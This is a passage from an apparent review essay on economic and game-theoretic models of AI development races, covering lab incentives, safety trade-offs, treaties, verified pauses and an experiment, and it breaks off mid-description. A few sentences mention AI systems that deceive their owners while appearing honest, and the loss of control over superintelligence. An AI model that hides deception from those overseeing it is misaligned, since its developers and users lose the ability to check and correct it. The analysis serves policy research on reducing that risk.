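More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the best two teams are likely to be closer together. The gap between them averages a third of *µ* with two teams and a sixth with five. But when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large, more teams mean less danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to about 0.5%.

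The more surprising result is that the risk is lowest when teams do not know whether they are ahead or behind, because they cannot tell when cutting corners would be worth the risk. That described AI research fairly well in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not which methods would work. It fits poorly now that labs test their models constantly and publish many of the scores. The practical choice today is between secrecy and openness, and which is safer in the model depends on the parameters. Openness is safer in the table when *e* is 0.5. But with two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 4, the risk is about 8% if each team knows only its own capability and 23% if capabilities are public.

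In this model the team with the highest score always wins, which makes cutting corners unusually tempting. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If two states have performance *k*₁ and *k*₂, meaning capability minus safety, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, but 99% of the time when *m* is 50. They find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gives up safety only if it gets a much better chance of winning in return.

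Luck also changes the case for openness. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close compete much harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so openness usually makes a race safer than secrecy does.

They illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. The Americans built as fast as they could. In 1961 they learned that they had about 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. The example for decisiveness is nuclear physics. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. Secrecy and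 spending grew as the estimates narrowed.

These cases are consistent with the model but are weak tests of it. Building more missiles is not obviously the same as making them less safe, and the outbreak of war in 1939 would have made physicists more secretive regardless of the estimates.

Both sides may also run dangerous experiments before either wins. The loser's carelessness then matters too, and each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and *e* is 1, states that do not know their own capability choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

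### Desperate laggards and safer technology

A government that distrusts a new technology can also wait to deploy it until it is better understood. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds this option to a model of a race between two states. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The weaker version is less likely to win the race but less likely to cause a disaster. A state at the top level can deploy without any danger.

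The option to wait changes which races are most dangerous. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, close races are the most dangerous, because a leader with a small lead can take few precautions without losing it. Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a race with a clear leader. Two states that are level can each deploy a version that they understand fairly well. A state one level behind can match that performance only with its most powerful version, which it understands badly. If it dreads losing and has a decent chance of success, it will deploy that version anyway. The leader may then take more risks too, hoping to win before its rival causes a disaster. But if the laggard has little chance of success or doesn't mind losing very much, it holds back, and the race is safer than a tie.

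American limits on chip exports to China could therefore lower the risk by leaving China too far behind to compete, or raise it by leaving China just far enough behind to take chances that it would not take as an equal. The model does not predict which would happen, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against choosing a policy on this basis. They see more promise in reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model.

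They also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, coming second is 0.3 times as bad as a disaster. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, neither state deploys it. Both wait, and if they draw level, they deploy the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version immediately. Given the example's other numbers, cutting the risk of each such deployment from 22% to 16% raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

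Drivers compensate for risk in the same way when they drive faster because they have seat belts. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe apply the idea to autonomous weapons. Governments have held back from fully autonomous weapons partly because they fear terrible mistakes, and a modest improvement in reliability might persuade them that the weapons are safe enough. This is a reason to take safety research further before sharing it, but only if the danger is holding governments back. If they would deploy a system anyway, safety research reduces the risk from it.

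### Racing for something nobody wants built

AI companies need the same chips and engineers to make AGI safer and to build it faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how firms divide these resources between safety and speed. In the paper, when an industry's fixed resources are split among more firms, the firms together devote more to speed and less to safety. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

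They also find that once an industry passes a certain size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a firm, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe is worth −10. Three firms are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Each firm then expects 0.4 × 10/3 − 0.6 × 10, or about −4.7. If one firm drops out and this lowers the chance of catastrophe to 55%, that firm expects −5.5, so it does better by staying, although all three would be better off if none of them raced. Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt the firm whether or not it took part.

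This would explain why the head of an AI company might sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. But a company that wanted rules to burden its smaller rivals might behave the same way, so this behaviour is weak evidence of a company's motives.

More resources, such as computing power, always bring AGI sooner in this model. They can also make it safer when only a few firms are competing, because each firm puts some of the extra resources into safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many firms. A government that taxed chips without considering the number of competitors could therefore increase the danger. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each.

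### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

If racing makes AI improve faster, researchers also have less time to study systems at each level before stronger ones arrive, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI*. Gan (2026) quantifies this loss in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three equal labs during a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate AI engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. Each lab puts 5% of that power into safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers.

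A year of safety research makes all later systems about 64% less dangerous. If a lab slows down, it will know more about safety by the time it builds its most powerful systems, but it will also spend longer with systems that are already dangerous. In Gan's main case, the extra knowledge matters more. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only increase the danger.

A lab should accept another month of delay if this reduces the danger enough to cover what the month costs. When one rule binds all the labs, a month is cheap, because nobody loses ground to anybody else. It costs only the usual discount for getting money later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A racing lab requires a reduction in danger of 8.3%, which is 33 times as much, for two reasons. A catastrophe would ruin all three labs but each counts only its own loss, which raises the requirement to 0.75%.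 Delay also makes a racing lab less likely to win the prize of commercial leadership, which adds the other 7.5%:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. With *κ* at 7.5%, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The 8.3% is a change in danger, which here means the sum of the monthly risks, not the overall probability of catastrophe.

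| What the labs do | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| They follow a common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

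The common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. If we remove the contest for the prize first, the risk falls to 12%, so the contest accounts for 91% of the cut. If we first make each lab count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the cut. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize.

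Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. So in milder cases, the danger that labs impose on others without compensating them may be a bigger problem than the prize.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs racing, from 53% with two to 81% with four. He assumes in these cases that if all the labs choose the same research share, the industry's total danger does not depend on how many there are, so the increase comes from incentives. If each extra lab also adds its own danger, each lab may do less research, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

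### Where these numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to win would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it doesn't predict that they will.

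That inference fails if AI is much less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe, which is below that limit. But the surveys did not ask respondents to assume a takeoff at full speed, and most would presumably give a higher figure under that assumption. The calibration also fails if a takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.

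The common rule also looks odd as a policy. After 69 months of doubling, each lab has about 2,900 times the computing power it started with, so even a research share of 0.06%, which sounds like a ban, is more than the whole lab had at the beginning. It is hard to see who would keep paying for so many chips while models improved so slowly, unless customers wanted much more of the AI they already had. A rule that allowed a year's delay is easier to imagine, but it would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

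The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. When Gan changed the inputs one at a time and adjusted the strength of the contest to match, removing the contest first still closed between 69% and 96% of the gap.

### One careful lab, open research and audits

Suppose only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace. Its two rivals cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The other two are still racing, and a catastrophe at either one would ruin the careful lab too.

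An 18-point cut in the chance of catastrophe would still be a remarkable achievement for one company, but few boards would agree to the sacrifice involved. The careful lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one firm's restraint. They expect that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals will slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and by speeding up if it is small. His main case lies exactly on the boundary, so rivals don't change their pace. Neither model supports a confident claim that a careful lab's restraint will lead its rivals to slow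 down, or that it will only help them win.

Open research does much better in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would be working on the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring every lab closer to the danger and the benefits at the same rate, so no lab could gain time by imposing risk on the others. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced.

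This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in whose model teams take no precautions when they are exactly level. But those teams can still get ahead by cutting safety, while under Gan's ideal version of open source, nothing a lab does can put it ahead.

Real releases fall well short of this ideal. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and labs can do their most valuable research in private. Gan also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign rivals. He omits the risk that terrorists would use published methods, because he counts only the danger that AI systems escape control or fail catastrophically. Open research might make a race between companies less intense while making other dangers worse.

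A less ambitious measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before by going faster.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs work harder on safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would offset part of the gain by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit. This is a milder form of the risk compensation that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe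 describe, because here the world still ends up safer.

All these figures assume that the audits change what labs do. Gan does not model whether auditors would find problems or whether companies would act on them, and the accord has no penalties for companies that ignore them.

### If safety helped to win

All these models assume that the prize is large, that rivals share the danger, and that safety slows development. The size of the prize has a big effect on the results. If a head start mattered half as much in Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75% to 49%. A head start would matter less if customers switched easily to whichever AI model was best.

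The second assumption is that a catastrophe would hurt everybody, including the competitors who stayed out. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that the race can stop only if developers themselves bear the losses from a catastrophe, and he calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. Liability could work for disasters that courts and companies survive. For anything worse, a government would have to charge developers in advance, for example by making them buy insurance, but no insurer could pay claims if civilisation ended. A large enough shared danger can also make rivals more careful. Gan cites a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which high risk rules out endless racing.

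The assumption that safety slows development is the easiest to question. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each unit of safety costs a team one unit of performance. Suppose it costs *λ* units instead, so that a team's score is *c* − *λs*. The same reasoning as before gives the leader's safety as

*s* = *D*/(*λe*)

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is 70% when *λ* is 1. It falls to 40% when *λ* is 0.5, and to nothing when *λ* is 0.3. So halving the cost of safety helps as much as halving the winner's advantage, and engineers may find it easier than diplomats do. If safety work actually improved performance, *λ* would be negative, and every team would choose complete safety in order to win. Competition would then make AI safer.

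Some safety work also makes AI more valuable to customers. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings to train a model called InstructGPT to follow instructions, a method that researchers had developed partly for safety. People preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Businesses will also pay more for an AI agent that does not delete their files or leak their customers' data.

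But customers reward only the safety they can see, and a system that deceives its owners may look just like an honest one, as in Hendrycks's scenario. A lab may need months to check which kind it has built, and few customers would notice if it skipped the check. Competing labs could therefore do plenty of work on the safety customers can see and too little on the kind that prevents catastrophes.

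Safety methods that are simpler and sacrifice less capability could help with the hidden part too, because a lab needs less reason to adopt them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds artificially written text to a model's initial training data and needs no new algorithms. Its developers report that it improves alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) and seems to have only a marginal effect on general ability. They call the capability lost and complexity added by a safety method its "safety tax", and expect labs to adopt methods with a low one. A lab could add such a method during a race without falling behind, but it would still have little reason to delay a release for months to find out whether the method had worked.

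## When rivals would hold back in their own interest

A lab or government has little reason to delay for safety while its rivals press on, but it may have a good reason if they would stop too. Many people assume that they would not. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner calling the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". Pessimists often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Payoffs like these, with country A's listed first, create one:

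| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races in either case, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this unless somebody can enforce it.

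A trust dilemma works like Rousseau's stag hunt, with joint restraint as the stag and racing as the rabbit:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 10 when both countries hold back and only 2 by racing alone, so it has no reason to race if it trusts B to hold back. But if A expects B to race, it does better to race too, which gets it 1 instead of 0. The countries may settle on restraint or on a race, depending on what each expects of the other.

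How much trust the rivals need depends heavily on the payoffs. With these numbers, A should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that B will. If racing alone paid 9 and racing together paid 5, A would still prefer joint restraint, but it would have to be more than 83% sure that B would hold back. Restraint may therefore be unlikely even if AI is a trust dilemma.

### The Manhattan Trap

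The numbers in the second table come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), although the printed version seems to have the 0s and 2s swapped. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme for AGI in 2024.

Katzke and Futerman grant the supporters of a race two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

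A rival that grasped what superintelligence meant would see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the project would need too many chips, power stations and researchers to stay secret. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because the United States loses its lead if a rival can steal the model, and the rival has only force left if it can't. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

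Even if the United States avoided a war, it would still have to control the AI it had built. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves very quickly, since rivals can copy or interrupt slow progress. But rapid improvement leaves researchers less time to find out whether their control methods still work, and losing control would be especially dangerous with a system that could defeat every army in the world.

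If the project succeeded and the system obeyed, the president, agency or company in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, and could stage a coup. That would defeat the usual reason for racing, which is to protect democracy from China.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a frightened government might race anyway. American officials might see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will race. But that calculation leaves out war and the loss of democracy. If each added an independent 10% risk, the project would have a 27% chance of causing at least one of the three, and holding back would be safer. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would also make holding back safer.

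The argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions and also think a race would be safe. It is weaker against someone who expects a long lead and AI that is easy to control. That person may prefer winning alone to joint restraint, which turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. But today the companies with the most capable models also sell them to the public, and they can move chips from serving customers to research.

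### How bad losing control would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when each kind of game arises. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries get −*C*. A country that pauses builds completely safe AI, while a country that races runs a 15% risk of losing control.

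The leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*))

where *σ* is uncertainty about the technology. A country that races against a pausing rival gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. When the two are level and *σ* is 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

The table shows results calculated from their formulas for different values of *C*. Except where noted, the countries are level, *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1.

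| Situation | Both race | Race or pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | never | above 2.2 |
| Losing hurts less (*W* = 0.7) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | never | above 5.2 |
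| One country leads by 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

In the starting case, a safe defeat is worth 0. A government that thinks defeat by its rival would be as bad as losing control of AI therefore has a *C* of 0, and it races. A government that thinks losing control would mean human extinction may have a *C* far above 9, in which case it pauses even if its rival does not. If its *C* is in between, it pauses only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

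Uncertainty favours restraint because it makes a burst of speed less likely to decide the race. A country with a clear lead can be careful without trusting its rival to do the same. With a lead of 0.2, it has a 62% chance of winning even if it pauses while the laggard races. But the laggard has little hope unless it cuts corners. Stafford and colleagues found similarly desperate laggards in their model.

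The 15% is a rough figure. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and on an older one that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Changing the figure has fairly little effect on the results. If it is 5% instead, the *C* at which restraint becomes possible is higher and the *C* at which it becomes certain is lower, because in this model a less risky race also brings a smaller gain in speed.

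A bigger problem is that Roussel and colleagues present their results as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence, when the choice in their model is closer to one between careful and hasty development. A country that "pauses" in the model can still win, and its AI is then perfectly safe. Under a real moratorium, nobody would win while it lasted, so a country that expected to win would have more to give up.

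### When a worse disaster deters nobody

In this model, a sufficiently terrible disaster makes both countries careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the latest version of his paper on the "suicide region", reaches the opposite conclusion. A country pays *I* to deploy AGI before its rival. With probability *π* the AI is safe and the country wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise everyone suffers a loss of *D*. If the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

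- for the leader, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the follower, −(1 − *π*)*D*

The follower suffers the disaster too, so *D* appears in both lines and cancels out when a country compares them. The country deploys whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, no matter how large *D* is.

Suppose the prize is worth 40, deployment costs 7, the AI has a 70% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each country 100. Leading is then worth −9 and following −30. A country afraid of coming second therefore deploys, even though it expects to lose by doing so and both countries would get 0 if neither deployed. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is above about 53, but the fearful country deploys for any prize above 10. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If a disaster cost each country 200, the upper end would rise to about 96 and the lower end would stay at 10.

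Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy. In effect, he considers only the case in the trust dilemma where the rival races. He says that models that find cooperation describe the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. His result is therefore compatible with Roussel and colleagues', which leaves a factual disagreement about where the United States and China now stand. Tan thinks they are already in the suicide region, but that seems premature, since neither country has AGI to deploy and China may not even be racing to superintelligence.

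Tan's more worrying result concerns countries that each believe they are the more careful one, though they can't both be right. In the same example, suppose a country thinks its own AI has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%. Letting the rival go first adds ten percentage points to the risk of a loss of 100. That is an expected loss of 10, which exceeds the cost of 7, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. A greater fear of disaster strengthens this motive, so persuading governments that AI is dangerous might speed up a race unless they also trust each other's engineers.

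Besides liability for developers, Tan suggests giving the loser part of the prize. With the original numbers, the loser's share would have to be

(1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*) = 30/67 ≈ 45%

before the countries waited as long as their joint interest requires. It is hard to imagine a country that expects to win a decisive military advantage agreeing to give away nearly half of it, though companies might share profits.

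### Two companies and a safety limit

Rivals in these models choose only once, but real companies can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a complete stop) to 1 (racing). Society can safely handle AI up to some level of capability, and that level rises at a speed *g* below 1. If either firm exceeds it, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

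A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *β*. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep pace with the safety limit, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but nobody runs any risk. Suppose the yearly risk above the limit is a constant *λ*, the firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, and they start level at the limit with profits of 1 a year. Then

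- pacing is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))
- racing is worth 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

With *r* = 0.1, *α* = 0.08, *β* = 0.04 and *g* = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Yearly risk of disaster | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.1 | Pacing only |

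When the yearly risk is 1%, firms do better by racing, so no firm will hold back for long. At 3%, both firms prefer pacing, and pacing is stable because a firm that speeds up finds its rival racing right behind it and ends up with about 11.1. But racing is also stable at 3%. A firm level with a racing rival gains nothing by slowing down, since the rival's AI brings the danger anyway. A firm slightly ahead can keep the world safe for a while by staying at the limit until its rival catches up. This avoids a 3% yearly risk but gives up profit at a rate of (1 − *g*)*α*, or 4% a year, so the firm keeps racing. At 5%, the avoided risk outweighs the lost profit, and the leader slows down even if its rival never will.

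The boundaries here are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 2% and (1 − *g*)*α* = 4%. Faster safety progress lowers both. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, they would fall to 0.8% and 1.6%, and firms facing a 1% risk could settle on pacing. Safety research helps in this model because firms that pace give up less growth. Stafford and colleagues showed that such research can also do harm by making a risky technology just safe enough to tempt governments that had been waiting.

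Firms also have to slow down early. If both firms are already above the limit, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, while still running the risk and forgoing growth. At a 3% risk, they are willing to wait if catching up will take less than about 2.6 years, but they race if it will take longer.

### What companies keep to themselves

This assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing, but a lab may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay, during which a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival will never close. In the example, firms still pace themselves with any delay shorter than about eight years if the risk is 3%, but the delay must be shorter than about eight months if the risk is 2.1%, which is barely enough to make pacing worthwhile.

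The eight-year limit in the example comes from rates that suit a mature industry. If all the yearly rates were ten times as high, one limit would be about ten months and the other about three weeks. Secrecy therefore matters most when the industry moves fast and pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the labs, so that rivals learn about new capabilities before release.

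Openness does not always help. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that rivals who learn they are close compete harder, and Tan expects something similar near the end of a race. Inspections would calm both sides while AGI was far away, but a country that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

The safety limit is also hard to see in practice, whereas in the model everyone knows exactly where it is. Two real companies could disagree by a year or more about which capabilities are safe, and each could then accuse the other of racing while sincerely believing that it was staying within the limit itself.

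### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also give a laggard a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology, while the agency's inspectors checked that they kept to civilian uses.

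A pact to hold back has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. The leader could help ensure this by sharing its discoveries gradually and stopping if the laggard cheated. Suppose the laggard has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100. It should agree to hold back in return for shared knowledge worth more than 10 to it, and the leader should offer that much if it expects to lose less by sharing than by facing a desperate rival.

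Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. Presumably, a laggard that is nearly even would ask for more than the leader would give, while a leader that is very far ahead has little to fear and so little reason to offer anything.

The exchange can also go wrong. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI is harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts than nuclear technology, because a method that makes a medical model more capable may do the same for a military one. A leader could more safely offer finished products, such as new medicines or access to a model that it runs on its own computers, but the laggard would then depend on the leader.

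### How long a verified pause could last

Companies and countries might be willing to pause if they could check on each other. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies his model of AI development to an agreement between two countries. He tests it against Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

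In Gan's main case, the follower is six months behind. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader, but it has less to learn as the gap closes. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead, but the leader would lose its position if it kept waiting. Some domestic safety rules could even raise the risk for the world by slowing the leader late in development, when a follower that caught up would also have very capable systems.

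If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but each could gain by secretly starting again. They can sustain the agreement if each gains at least as much from cooperating as it spends on the monitoring needed to deter cheating. This gets harder with time because computing power doubles every six months during the pause. After two years, the follower has 16 times as much as when the pause began. If it cheated then, it would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The leader would have less time to discover the cheating and respond, so it would need more inspectors to deter the follower.

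In Gan's example, the agreement holds until month 18.9. If both countries also do the same amount of verified safety research, it holds until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. Even the longest of these periods is well short of the five years in Plan A. The countries could make the agreement last longer by limiting new chips as well as new models, but their AI customers would then have less computing power.

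Countries have less time when they are more evenly matched. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The months are illustrative, because Gan assumed what each country would gain and what resources monitoring would use. He leaves out the risk that inspectors who can audit a data centre also learn how to sabotage it, which may be the biggest drawback for a nervous government. It is also harder to show another country that an AI system has particular properties, such as respect for that country's sovereignty, than to count chips. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes open technical problems in doing this. A developer can include a rule about sovereignty in a model's instructions, but current training methods sometimes fail to make models follow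 their rules.

### Doubters, outsiders and ambitious leaders

Governments act on their own estimates of the danger, and those estimates may differ. Suppose the countries are level, as in the starting case of Roussel and colleagues' model, but one government puts *C* at 10 and the other puts it at 1. The worried government pauses whatever happens, and the other races. The worried one then has an 18% chance of winning and still faces most of the danger. It would have to persuade its rival that the danger is real, and the rival would have good reason to suspect a trick.

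Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, and the Bletchley Declaration later that year, in which 28 countries, including China, acknowledged the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. But the companies did not pause, and signing a declaration requires very little of a country. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model, treats whether the conditions for restraint exist today as a separate question.

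A serious but limited accident might change minds. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such an accident would help if it convinced both governments that losing control would be worse than they had thought. Tan expects these "warning shots" to fail because winning would be as valuable as before. An accident would probably help most early on, before either side felt committed to deploying first.

Trust is harder to sustain with more rivals. If a country is 95% sure that each of ten rivals will hold back, and their choices are independent, it can be only about 60% sure that all ten will. Few countries now have enough chips to matter, so an agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the danger. It would also have to apply to their companies, and it would become less useful as other countries built their own data centres.

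The hardest case for all these models is a leader who wants to win more than to survive. The models give each country a single set of interests, but its rulers may have others. A ruler who expects to hold the concentrated power that Katzke and Futerman describe may find it attractive, even though ordinary citizens have good reason to fear it. Suppose a ruler values joint restraint at 10 and a disaster at 0, and would win a race against a restrained rival unless a disaster happened first. If the chance of disaster is 15%, he will race if he values sole dominance at more than about 11.8.

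People in charge of dangerous projects have sometimes been far more cautious than that. Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the Manhattan Project, recalled the early worry that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. But Compton was a scientist with a calculation his colleagues could check, and nobody can yet do a similar one for superintelligence. A president with four years in office has to rely on experts who disagree, and may get credit for winning long before anyone knows whether the risk was worth taking.

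## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

Most formal models of racing assume that competitors work out which choice serves them best. Real people may misjudge the odds, copy their rivals or hate losing. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of strangers to race each other online.

### A race for £2

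Each player acted as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half.

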